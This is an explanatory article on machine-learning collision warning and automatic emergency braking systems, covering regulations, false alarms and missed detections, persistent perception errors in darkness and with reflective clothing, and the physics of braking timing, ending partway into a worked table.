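# Safety of machine-learning collision warning and automatic braking systems: false alarms, missed detections and activation timing

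## What these systems do and the ways they can be wrong

Forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) are driver-assistance functions in road vehicles. Sensors at the front of the vehicle measure what lies ahead, and software works out whether the vehicle is about to hit it. FCW alerts the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration but does not brake. AEB applies the brakes, or strengthens the driver's own braking, when the software computes that a collision is imminent. Most new cars have both functions, usually using the same sensors.

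These systems mainly address rear-end collisions, in which a driver runs into a vehicle that has stopped or is moving more slowly in the same lane. Such collisions made up 32.5 percent of all US crashes in 2019, more than any other type, but only 7.1 percent of fatal crashes, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In this rule, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, made automatic emergency braking (AEB) compulsory for future cars. The rule also covers pedestrians, 6,272 of whom died on US roads in 2019. About three quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

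### One event, from sensor to brake

A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a stopped car in the same lane. The driver of the moving car is looking down at a phone.

Engineers express the urgency of such a situation as time to collision (TTC), the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. It is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. For a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a stationary car 70 metres ahead, the TTC is 70 / 13.9, or about 5 seconds. If the other car were moving away at 20 km/h, the closing speed would drop to 30 km/h and the TTC would be 8.4 seconds. If both cars were doing 50 km/h in the same direction, the TTC would be infinite however small the gap, which is one reason engineers cannot rely on it alone.

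The sensors are usually a radar, a camera or both. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly and works without light. Software can use a camera's images to tell a stopped car from a metal plate in the road. NHTSA estimated that only 5 percent of new vehicles would need an added radar to meet its rule.

Perception, where machine learning is well established, turns these signals into a list of objects. A neural network trained on images in which people have marked the vehicles and pedestrians draws a box around each one it finds and attaches a confidence value. Systems divide the work between sensors in different ways. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), the radar locates the target and the learned camera model only checks the small patch of the image where the radar points. Tracking software then joins the detections from successive frames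 into one object with a position, a speed and an acceleration.

In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) describe a deliberately simple AEB program they wrote at the Technical University of Darmstadt to study how to judge its interventions. For threat assessment, the program considers every road user within a 60-degree field of view and a range of 200 metres. It projects each road user's path and the car's own path up to 5 seconds ahead and checks whether the two will touch. A predicted collision has to persist for more than 0.3 seconds before the program goes further, so that a momentary glitch doesn't trigger the brakes. The car in the example travels 4 metres in that time.

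The program then compares the TTC with two thresholds, braking partially below 1.6 seconds and fully below 0.6 seconds. Betschinske and Peters based both thresholds on PreSafe, an early commercial system from 2009. The car in the example reaches the first threshold 22 metres from the stopped car. If nothing slowed it after that, it would reach the second at 8 metres, which is too close to stop from 50 km/h even with full braking, so much of the benefit comes from the earlier partial braking.

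The driver should have had a warning by then. UN Regulation 152, the international rule for AEB in cars and vans, sets a minimum lead time for crashes with a car ahead. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reprints the regulation in a draft for consultation. If the closing speed is too high for the system to avoid the crash by itself, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before the braking, though the two may come together if the hazard appears too suddenly for that. In the example, a lead of 0.8 seconds puts the warning at a TTC of 2.4 seconds, when the car ahead is 33 metres away. During emergency braking, the system must demand at least 5 m/s² of deceleration, a little over half of what the regulation treats as achievable on a dry road with good grip. The driver can cancel the warning and the braking at any time by steering away or flooring the accelerator.

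Most of these steps after perception have traditionally been hand-written rules, such as the two thresholds above. These rules are easy to inspect but crude. When Betschinske and Peters replayed drone recordings of ordinary traffic through their program, it never braked in 35,961 km of motorway driving, but it braked at least 169 times in 602 km of driving through intersections, about once every 3.6 km. Production systems add many more conditions to their thresholds, but they face the same difficulty, because a crossing car that will clear the lane in a second produces very similar values in a formula to one that will not.

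Carmakers have therefore begun to replace the rule with a learned decision. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto has put into hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, the first learned AEB decision in mass production. The model takes the last 60 frames of tracked data (the position, velocity, acceleration and heading of the car and the road users around it) rather than images, and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. The car brakes when the score passes a threshold. Perception and tracking still run first, so any object they lose is also missing from the model's input.

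### Kinds of warning and braking

With FCW alone, the driver must act to avoid the crash. The US legal standard for AEB, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a warning sound of at least 800 hertz, pulsing 6 to 12 times a second, and a steady red symbol near the driver's line of sight. If the driver in the example hears the warning at 33 metres and starts braking one second later, as in the US test procedure, about 19 metres remain. That is enough to stop if the driver brakes firmly, but many drivers brake too softly.

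AEB therefore has two functions. Crash imminent braking applies the brakes when the driver has done nothing. Dynamic brake support adds force when the driver is braking but not hard enough. The US standard tests both against a stopped target, at speeds up to 80 km/h without manual braking and up to 100 km/h with it, and the car must not touch the target. Unwanted braking is harder to define for brake support, since the driver is already slowing the car. In the standard's false-activation tests, peak deceleration must stay less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) above what the driver's own braking would produce.

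Pedestrian AEB follows the same steps for people on foot. A pedestrian is small and can step into the lane from the side, so there may be little time between the first sign of danger and the last moment to brake. The rules allow for this. Regulation 152 requires the pedestrian warning to come no later than the braking, rather than 0.8 seconds before it. The US standard requires pedestrian AEB to work at speeds up to 73 km/h, compared with 145 km/h for AEB that responds to vehicles.

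### How common they are

In 2016 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers, brokered a voluntary commitment by twenty manufacturers to fit FCW and AEB to nearly all their vehicles. Together the manufacturers had more than 99 percent of the US light-vehicle market. In NHTSA's figures for 2017, 73 percent of Audi's vehicles met the terms, compared with 20 percent of General Motors', 2 percent of Ford's and none of Porsche's. By 2022 about 90 percent of new light vehicles had AEB, and by the end of 2023 all twenty companies had met the commitment for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds (3.9 tonnes), according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

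The last part of the automakers' commitment to automatic emergency braking covered heavy pickups and large vans of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). On 2 December 2026, IIHS announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* that this part was complete, after Stellantis had fitted the system to every vehicle it built in that class over the preceding production year. The target was 95 percent of all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds combined, so a company could in principle have met it with a lower share among its heaviest models.

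These shares cover only new vehicles, not everything on the road, and they are a poor measure of how well the systems work. A system counted towards the commitment if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. When NHTSA argued for a binding standard, it pointed out that most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above that range. Many current models perform far better than the minimum, but not well enough to satisfy NHTSA. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for the US standard from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites tests in which model-year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The European Union, which has different performance requirements, has required AEB on newly registered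 cars since July 2024.

### A brake for a car that already has a driver

These systems are designed for a driver who is expected to act first. Regulation 152 describes a system that brakes "in the event that the driver does not respond to the warning". Typically the driver has not noticed the hazard, and an attentive driver should rarely feel the system intervene.

In a driverless car, by contrast, software already does the driving, including routine braking, and emergency braking is a final backup. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a report on an entry to a simulated driving competition, shows why that backup can still be necessary. The driving model lost more points to collisions, mostly with much slower vehicles ahead, than to anything else. In 178 front collisions, the median speed at impact was 11.9 metres per second (43 km/h), and there was nobody in the simulated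 car who could have intervened.

When a human is driving, designers can delay automatic braking because most threatening situations end when someone brakes or steers. Each tenth of a second of delay gives the driver more time to act first. Waiting also spares a competent driver from sudden braking that the traffic behind does not expect. However, the system then acts late, sometimes too late to prevent the crash. The driver is also a poor backup when the system fails, because the people who need AEB most are the ones who are not looking.

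### What counts as an error

Engineers sort the outcomes by two questions: did the system brake, and was braking necessary?

| | System brakes | System does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Braking necessary | True positive | False negative |
| Braking unnecessary | False positive | True negative |

Using the table requires a definition of "necessary", and Betschinske and Peters found three in the literature. Some researchers go by what the driver expects of the system, some by a measure of how dangerous the situation was, and some by the outcome, so that braking was necessary only if a crash would otherwise have happened. Suppose a car slows to turn off the road, and the driver behind has seen it and plans to pass with a metre to spare. If AEB brakes, the braking was unnecessary judged by the outcome, but quite possibly necessary judged by a measure of danger. Whether it was necessary judged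 by the driver's expectations depends on the driver. Any published error rate therefore depends on which definition was used, and two companies' figures may not be comparable.

A false positive in the strict sense, or false activation, is a warning or braking when no collision threatens. One well-known cause is a steel trench plate, the kind that road crews lay over a hole, and the US standard tests for this by driving the car over one. A nuisance alarm is a warning about a real object that the driver judges unnecessary, such as a buzzer for a stopped car that the driver has already seen and is about to brake for. The system may have detected the car perfectly, so a better camera would not help, but a later warning or some way of telling that the driver is paying attention might. Both kinds of error wear down drivers' patience. Under Regulation 152, false warnings and false braking should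 not be so common that people switch the system off.

A braking system's recall is the share of real threats for which it brakes, and its precision is the share of its activations that are justified. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, an early version of the braking rule reacted at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 collisions, a recall of 93 percent. It also braked in 29 of 46 runs in which nothing was wrong, mostly for cars parked at the kerb, because the box that the detector drew around a parked car seen at an angle extended into the lane. Across both sets, 38 of 67 activations were justified, a precision of 57 percent.

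That figure makes the rule look better than it would on the road, because nearly half of the runs in the sample were crashes, whereas almost every minute of real driving is harmless. If there were a thousand harmless runs for each real threat, the same rule would brake without cause about 680 times for every crash it caught. High recall is easy to achieve if false alarms are ignored, since a car that brakes for everything never misses a threat. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the system braked in all 33 staged threats and also in all 3 sessions that contained no threat. Three sessions are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but high recall accompanied by false alarms is a familiar pattern.

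Precision is also much easier than recall to measure in customers' cars. Every activation leaves a record that somebody can review. Wang and colleagues used such records to report more than 100 justified activations for each false one over a billion kilometres, a precision above 99 percent. A missed threat leaves no such record unless it ends in a crash or the driver brakes hard, so researchers have to estimate recall mostly from staged tests and reconstructed accidents.

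Misses, too, come in two kinds. A missed detection is a real obstacle that the perception system does not report, or reports too late to be useful. A missed activation is a real threat for which the system does not warn or brake in time, whatever the cause. Either can happen without the other. In the radar-guided system, the camera check had a recall of 0.994, so it rejected a few real obstacles, yet the car braked in every staged threat, presumably because another frame soon follows a rejected one. Conversely, the camera may detect a pedestrian in good time, but the car may still not brake because the system wrongly predicts that the person will stop at the kerb, or because the car is doing 80 km/h and its pedestrian braking works only up to 73 km/h.

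## How learned perception finds obstacles, misses them or reports false ones

Every later step in an AEB system works from the list of objects that perception produces. The car will not brake for a stopped vehicle missing from that list, however well the engineers chose their thresholds, and it may make an emergency stop on an empty motorway if perception lists a bridge as a stopped vehicle.

### From image to confirmed object

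A forward camera typically takes 20 to 30 images a second. If an image has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a car 1.8 metres wide appears about 66 pixels wide at 50 metres, and a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide appears about 29 pixels wide. At 100 metres, both pixel widths halve.

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of detectors. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) explain how it works in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, as part of the documentation for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian AEB system that runs in a simulator. The neural network divides the image into a grid of cells. For each cell it outputs candidate boxes, a confidence score for each box and an estimated class. A single car produces many overlapping candidates because several neighbouring cells contain part of it.

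The software then discards every candidate whose score is below a threshold. The threshold need not be 0.5. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* describes one below 0.08, chosen to allow very few misses.

The software then removes duplicate boxes by keeping the highest-scoring one and deleting any other that overlaps it too much. It measures overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This goes wrong when two real objects overlap in the image. If two pedestrians fill boxes of the same size, 40 pixels wide, and one stands 10 pixels to the side of the other, the boxes share 30 pixels of a combined width of 50, an overlap of 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the software deletes one of the pedestrians. Some newer detectors avoid this problem because they are trained to output each object once. In *Albireo*, Taherin, Cano and colleagues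 (2026) tested two of these detectors on dashcam video.

The software then tracks each object from image to image, usually with a Kalman filter, which estimates the object's position and motion and the uncertainty of that estimate. For each new image, the filter predicts where the object should appear. If a new box matches the prediction, the software corrects the estimate. If no box matches, the filter extrapolates from the object's last known motion, and the uncertainty grows. After a set number of misses, the software stops tracking the object.

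Carrying objects forward is useful because detectors often lose an object for a frame or two and then find it again. When Taherin and colleagues filled these short gaps with the predicted box, average precision on 200 dashcam clips rose from 0.57–0.58 to 0.617. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall over all score thresholds. They filled gaps only for objects last detected with high confidence, and only for a limited number of frames, since otherwise the software would keep reporting vehicles that had left. Their aim was to save energy, and they do not claim that the method is fit for safety-critical use.

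In the last step, confirmation, the software waits until an object has appeared several times before it acts, because a detector occasionally reports something in a single frame that isn't there. Suppose a detector reports a real car in 90 percent of frames and a non-existent one in 1 percent, and the software requires three frames in a row. If errors in different frames are independent, a real car appears in three given frames with probability 0.9³, or 73 percent, and a non-existent one with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. At 20 frames a second, the third frame comes 0.1 seconds after the first, and a car at 80 km/h travels 2.2 metres in that time.

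The chance of confirming a real car rises from 73 percent after three frames to above 99 percent after ten frames, or half a second, because each new frame gives the detector another opportunity to complete three detections in a row. At 72,000 frames an hour, the one-in-a-million chance of a false confirmation amounts to about one confirmed false car every 14 hours of driving. Without the three-in-a-row rule, the detector would produce 720 false reports an hour.

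All of this depends on the errors being independent, and most causes of error last much longer than one frame.

### What radar adds and what it lacks

Radar errors mostly have different causes from camera errors. Radar measures distance by timing the echo of its radio waves, and closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect). A single camera has to infer both from the size and position of things in the image. According to *CLOCs-R* (2026), a paper on long-range detection, automotive radars reach 250 metres or more and are less affected by bad weather than cameras are.

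Radar returns are also sparse and noisy, and they lack reliable height. *Doracamom* (2025) attributes this to the coarse angular resolution of conventional automotive radar. At a distance of 100 metres, a bridge 5 metres above the sensor is less than 3 degrees above the horizontal, so a radar that cannot separate such small vertical angles detects it as a large stationary reflector straight ahead. Newer "4D" radars also measure elevation, but the review *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that antenna size and calibration still limit their accuracy. Their returns are also still too sparse to outline an object well.

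The Doppler effect reveals only motion along the line between the radar and the object. When a pedestrian crosses at a right angle, the most important motion is sideways, so the software has to estimate it from several frames or from the camera. Signal processing also usually removes echoes that are too weak compared with their surroundings before any learned model receives the data, and this can remove a person's faint echo.

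One of the two main ways to combine camera and radar is object-level fusion, in which the camera's detector finds the objects and the software attaches radar echoes to them. One such method, CenterFusion, looks for echoes in the wedge of space behind each camera box and uses them to correct the object's distance and speed. According to *CLOCs-R*, this sharply reduced speed errors on a public driving dataset but hardly improved detection, because the radar could only refine what the camera had already found. If the camera misses a pedestrian in the dark, the system misses them too, even when the radar picks up a clear echo.

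In feature-level fusion, a network merges intermediate results from the camera and radar, often on a map of the road seen from above, before it identifies objects. Weak evidence from each sensor can then add up to a detection. But the network has to place the camera's information at the right distance on the map. The survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists errors in estimated depth and poor alignment between the sensors among the weaknesses of these methods.

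The rule for combining the sensors matters as much as the sensors do. If the camera finds 95 percent of obstacles and the radar 90 percent, with independent errors, a system that needs both to agree finds 85.5 percent, and a system that accepts either finds 99.5 percent. The second system also makes more false reports, because it brakes for the mistakes of both sensors. Independence is more reasonable to assume between a camera and a radar than between frames, since darkness hampers a camera but barely affects a radar.

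### Objects that are not there

A steel plate on the road or a bridge over it causes false reports because, like a stopped vehicle, it returns a strong radar echo and approaches the car at the car's own speed. Without height data, the radar cannot distinguish between the three. Designers can make the software ignore echoes from objects it has never detected moving, but it would then also ignore a queue of stationary traffic beyond a bend. Most designs therefore rely on the camera to identify the object, but at long range the object covers only a few dozen pixels of the image.

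Reflections can also cause detection errors. A radar wave can bounce off a guardrail or tunnel wall on its way back, so the echo arrives late and from the wrong direction, and the software places a vehicle where there is none. Wu and colleagues list such indirect paths, along with interference and clutter from the surroundings, among the causes of false, missing or unstable returns. Cameras can produce similar errors when a car-shaped shadow falls across the lane, a wet road reflects an object or a van has a picture of a person on its back.

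Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that false detections in traffic come mainly from fixed features of a place seen from certain angles. If cars with the same software approach a fixed feature, such as a bridge, in the same lane, they are therefore all likely to make the same mistake until the viewing angle changes.

Training can reduce such errors if the training images contain enough of the objects that cause them. One lesson Borg and colleagues drew from SMIRK is that simulators are especially weak at supplying these objects. A simulator can generate as many pedestrians as the engineers want, but its examples of other objects are only as varied as the scenery someone has drawn.

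### Real obstacles that go unreported

AAA, the US motoring organisation, tested automatic braking for pedestrians in the dark for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Testers drove four cars at 40 km/h, with low beams and no street lighting, towards an adult dummy crossing the road at 5 km/h. They made five runs with each car. The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs, whereas in 2019 earlier versions of the same four models had failed in all 16 runs and given no warnings. The improvement varied by model. The Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in all five runs, the Tesla Model 3 in four, the Honda Accord in two and the Chevrolet Malibu in one.

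The Accord's results show that darkness can delay a detection as well as prevent it. In daylight the car warned at 17 to 18 metres from the dummy. At night it did not react in two of five runs, and in the other three it warned at 7 to 11 metres. At 40 km/h a car covers 7 metres in about 0.6 seconds, and in the run with the 7-metre warning the Accord hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h.

Occlusion, where something blocks the view, also shortens the time. If a person steps out from behind a parked van 2 metres from the middle of the car's path and walks at 5 km/h, they reach the middle in 1.4 seconds. In that time a car at 40 km/h travels 16 metres. The detector must find the person, and the tracker must confirm them, before the car is too close to brake in time.

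#### Reflective clothing

Reflective clothing makes people easier for drivers to see. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested for IIHS whether it also helps pedestrian AEB. They drove three 2023 model-year small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. All three had cameras and two also had radar. The dummy wore black, black with a reflective jacket, black with 3-centimetre reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white. The researchers lit the crosswalk at 0, 10 or 20 lux; US authorities recommend 20 lux. They ran each combination up to three times.

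The cars hit the dummy in 59 percent of 167 runs. The Subaru Forester hit it in one of its 53 runs, the Honda CR-V in 84 percent of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent. The table gives the average speed reductions for the Honda and the Mazda on low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V at 0 / 10 / 20 lux | Mazda CX-5 at 0 / 10 / 20 lux |
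|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% / 9% / 39% | 30% / 31% / 84% |
| Black, reflective jacket | 0% / 0% / 0% | 53% / 58% / 62% |
| Black, reflective strips | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| White | 0% / 95% / 62% | 38% / 33% / 32% |

Neither car slowed at all for the strips. Lack of light cannot explain this, because the Mazda slowed by 84 percent for plain black clothing under the brightest lighting but not at all when the same outfit had strips. Kidd and Spivey say the cause is unclear, but suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline, so that the software processed separate bright segments instead of a complete person. They also note that test organisations all use dummies built to the same specification, which may encourage manufacturers to tune their software too narrowly. The samples are small and the researchers ran no significance tests, so the exact percentages deserve less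 weight than the repeated finding that the cars did not slow.

Road workers, however, wear reflective strips on fluorescent fabric rather than on black, and Kidd and Spivey left open how the systems respond to that combination. Nine months after the IIHS release, AAA tested it by dressing its dummy in the fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands that US roadworkers commonly wear. In daylight, the outfit did not worsen the results of any of the four cars. At night, the cars avoided 13 of 20 collisions instead of 12, but the results varied by car. The Malibu went from one success to three, the Model 3 from four to five, and the Camry stayed at five. The Accord went from two to none and gave no warnings. Five runs are too few to be sure that the Accord's drop was real, but the result matches the CR-V's, and Honda makes both cars.

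#### Motorcycles, trailers and children

Narrow and very large vehicles cause similar trouble. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) describes tests in which researchers from IIHS and the Canadian transport department drove five cars from model years 2021 and 2022 towards 19 vehicles and dummy targets at 50, 60 and 71 km/h. The cars warned in about 9 out of 10 runs at the standard car target, fewer than 8 out of 10 at a school bus, a fire engine and two kinds of trailer, and about 7 out of 10 at the two motorcycle targets. All five cars had earned the top rating in the older IIHS test, which used only a car target.

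Motorcycles are hard to detect because they are small and return a weaker radar echo. Small size cannot explain why trailers are also hard to detect. David Kidd, who worked on both IIHS studies, suggested that their dimensions did not suit the detection software. The back of a trailer is flat, high off the ground and has no rear window, so it looks little like the back of a car.

Tougher IIHS tests, which use a motorcycle, a car and a real trailer as targets, show that manufacturers have since improved considerably. In IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025), 22 of 30 vehicles earned one of the two best ratings, compared with 3 of the first 10 a year earlier. The motorcycle target was still the most common reason for a lower rating. Every vehicle rated poor hit it at 50 km/h, and all the vehicles in the second-best group hit it at 70 km/h, although they stopped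 for the car target in most runs.

In October 2026, IIHS (2026) published its first results for cargo vans and heavy pickups. Several vehicles gave no warning and did not slow in most of the motorcycle runs. In the pedestrian tests, several did worse with a child in daylight than with an adult at night. In some runs, the software detected the child dummy at a distance and then lost it as the vehicle came closer. IIHS thinks the reason may be the tall front end, which can hide a short person from a sensor mounted near the rear-view mirror. If so, the system loses sight of the child when a collision is most imminent, and training on more images of children would not fix the problem.

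### Errors that last

The reflective tape, darkness, bonnet and bridge that caused the failures in these tests all persist from one frame to the next. Images taken 0.05 seconds apart are nearly identical, so the network's output on them is nearly identical too. Motro and Ghosh start their work on tracking from the same idea, that detection errors depend on the object and its surroundings, which change slowly.

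A simple model of this has two states, one in which the detector reports the object and one in which it does not, with a certain chance of switching between them at every frame. The model is described by the share of time in each state and the average time before a change. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses such a model to generate gaps of different lengths in a simulated car's list of objects.

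Applied to the earlier example, the model keeps the same average rates of 90 percent detection and 1 percent false reports, but misses and false reports now come in runs averaging half a second, or ten frames.

| | Independent errors | Errors in runs of 0.5 s on average |
|---|---|---|
| Real car reported in three given frames | 73% | 88% |
| Real car missed in ten given frames | 1 in 10 billion | 4% |
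| False car reported in three given frames | 1 in a million | 0.8% |
| Confirmed false cars per hour | 0.07 | 58 |

The first row improves, because a detector that has found the car tends to keep finding it. The others get far worse. The three-frame rule removes almost none of the long false reports, which now occur about once a minute. Waiting for more frames would help, but the car travels another 1.1 metres during each extra frame at 80 km/h. Real systems do not brake once a minute, because their detectors are better than this one and they also require that the object is in the car's path and on course for a collision. The half-second is also an illustration. But in real systems too, the per-frame error rate that detector tests usually report is a poor guide to how often a dangerous run of errors will happen.

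*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, presents a method for estimating the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors from the probabilities of the single-frame errors in it. The method uses a separate formula for each driving condition, because rain can make successive errors dependent on one another in a way that clear weather does not. Such a sequence may last only a few frames, as in an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), where a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and the researchers calculate that five more lead to a crash.

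Persistence also affects how a tracker should treat a miss. Motro and Ghosh describe a car that their system had tracked for some time and then lost for three frames, probably because it was far away and its black paint absorbed the sensor's laser light. Before the gap, the tracker's probability that the car existed was 0.999. If misses are independent and each has a 5 percent chance, three in a row are strong evidence that the car has gone, and the probability falls to 0.11. If misses tend to come together, the second and third add little evidence, and the probability falls only to 0.875. This difference determines whether the next detection continues the old track or starts a new one.

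Perception software takes time to start tracking a new object, which can delay braking if the vehicle ahead briefly drops out of detection. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, measured this delay in a driving simulator by temporarily removing the vehicle ahead from the car's list of objects. The car had a simple AEB rule that braked when the TTC fell below 1.2 seconds. In motorway following, removals longer than 0.4 seconds delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average, and the car crashed in 27.3 percent of runs, compared with none when perception worked normally. The lowest TTC fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. The crashes happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the software treated it as a new object. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer crashes, but the car came within a metre of the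 vehicle ahead in 34.6 percent of runs, up from 2.3 percent.

The researchers inserted the gaps themselves, so these percentages measure the effects of gaps, not how often they occur. A better tracker would have bridged some of them. But the delay was longer than the shortest gaps that caused it, and at a closing speed of 80 km/h, the distance to an obstacle shrinks by 13 metres in 0.6 seconds.

The timing of missing observations matters as well as their number. *GateTrace* (2026) tested this outside driving, with software that counts people crossing a line in crowd videos. With about half of the observations deleted, the software still found about 90 percent of the crossings when the deletions were scattered, but about 22 percent when they formed one continuous block.

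### Confidence scores and unfamiliar conditions

A detector's confidence scores can be read as probabilities only if they match how often the detector is right, so that nine in ten boxes scored 0.9 contain a real object. Engineers can check this on labelled images, and neural networks often fail the check, usually because their scores are too high. If only 70 percent of the boxes scored 0.9 are real, software that uses the scores as probabilities and treats three such boxes from successive frames as independent evidence will calculate a one in a thousand chance that all three are wrong. The actual chance is 27 in a thousand if the errors are independent, and higher if they tend to persist from frame to frame.

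Engineers can correct a detector's confidence scores by comparing them with its actual success rate, but the correction holds only in conditions like those of the comparison. Fog, snow or a new type of vehicle can change the relationship between score and success rate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, illustrate this with a simulated cruise control that uses a YOLO detector. In rain and fog, the detector missed one vehicle and gave a lower score to another that was quite close. They point out that an ordinary sensor comes with a specification of its errors, whereas the conditions in which learned perception stops working have not been well mapped.

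They first collect data on how far the detector's estimates stray from the truth. While driving, the software works out all the situations that could have produced the current estimate and responds to the most dangerous of them. In 45 simulated scenarios in which the original system had behaved unsafely, the correction kept the car safe in 33 and lengthened journeys by 2.8 percent on average. They attribute the 12 failures to gaps in the correction itself, which was also learned from data. This caution suits cruise control because slowing slightly does little harm, but an AEB system that always responded to the worst case would brake hard for shadows.

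Another approach is to look for unfamiliar inputs directly. SMIRK compares each input with the training data and flags those that differ too much. This check is useful because a detector outputs a box and a score for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data. But the flag doesn't identify what is in the road, so rejecting flagged detections can prevent a false activation caused by a shadow and can also stop the system from braking for a pedestrian in unusual clothes.

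## When to brake: the physics of activation timing

Once the perception system has confirmed an obstacle in the car's path, the software must determine when to brake. The latest moment at which braking can still prevent a collision depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the road's grip, and can be calculated with basic mechanics.

### The last moment to brake

A car that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/2a metres. At speed v, the time to collision (TTC) over that distance is v/2a. If full braking starts at this TTC, the car stops just short of a stationary obstacle. If it starts any later, the car hits the obstacle.

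On a dry road, a is about 9 m/s². A car at 30 km/h then needs 3.9 metres to stop, and the last moment to brake comes at a TTC of 0.46 seconds. At 80 km/h the figures are 27 metres and 1.23 seconds. At 145 km/h, the top speed in the US standard, they are 90 metres and about 2.2 seconds. A stopped car 90 metres away is only about 37 pixels wide in the earlier example camera image.

Small delays in braking greatly increase impact speed. If braking from 80 km/h starts 0.1 seconds too late, the car needs 2.2 metres more than the available distance to stop, and it hits the obstacle at 23 km/h. That is still far better than not braking, since the car has lost 92 percent of its kinetic energy before impact.

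Real brakes also take time to build up force. *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems* (Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues, 2017) assumes a delay of 0.065 seconds for a compact car, followed by deceleration that rises steadily to 10 m/s² over 0.4 seconds. Braking must therefore start about 0.27 seconds earlier at any speed, to make up for the delay and about half of the build-up time. At 60 km/h, this moves the last moment to brake from a TTC of 0.83 seconds to 1.09 seconds.

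Sensing and computing add further delay. For automatic braking at 120 km/h, *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) quotes 170 milliseconds to sense that braking is necessary, about 50 for detection error and 200 for the brakes to act. The car travels about 14 metres in that time. Designers know roughly how long these delays are and can add them to the trigger threshold, but the software then has to decide to brake that much earlier.

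Grip is harder to allow for, because software can tell how much is available only when the tyres are close to their limit. If a wet road allows 5 m/s², the last moment to brake from 80 km/h is 2.2 seconds before collision, instead of 1.23 on a dry road. Software that wrongly assumes a dry road will brake at 1.23 seconds and hit the obstacle at 53 km/h, but if it always assumes a wet road, it will brake about a second earlier than necessary on every dry day.

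### When the vehicle ahead is moving

If the vehicle ahead holds a steady speed, the car behind only has to slow to that speed, so the closing speed replaces v in the formulas. A car doing 100 km/h behind a lorry doing 60 can wait to brake until the TTC is 0.62 seconds and the gap is 6.9 metres.

Engineers often calculate the required deceleration, which is how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision if it started now. If the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady speed, this equals the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the hardest braking available. According to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), when this number is 1 or more, the car can no longer avoid the accident by braking, provided that the other vehicle moves as assumed.

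Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues (2014), in *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving*, express the same information in seconds. Their "time to brake" is the time left before braking has to start. It equals the TTC minus v/2a and reaches zero when the brake threat number reaches 1. They take TTC from John Hayward, who used it in 1972 to identify near misses in traffic. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, credit the idea behind the brake threat number to Jansson and Gustafsson, who in 2008 based a collision-avoidance decision on required acceleration.

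Required deceleration is most useful when the vehicle ahead is braking. If that vehicle travels at v₂ and slows at a₂, it will stop after another v₂²/2a₂ metres. The car behind can use that distance as well as the gap d, so its required deceleration is v₁² / 2(d + v₂²/2a₂), where v₁ is its own speed. (The formula assumes that the vehicle ahead stops first. If the two speeds have to match before then, the required deceleration is a₂ plus the closing speed squared over 2d.)

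Suppose two cars are driving at 80 km/h, 20 metres apart. The front car brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops, and the driver behind does nothing.

| Time since the front car braked | Gap | TTC | Required deceleration | Brake threat number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
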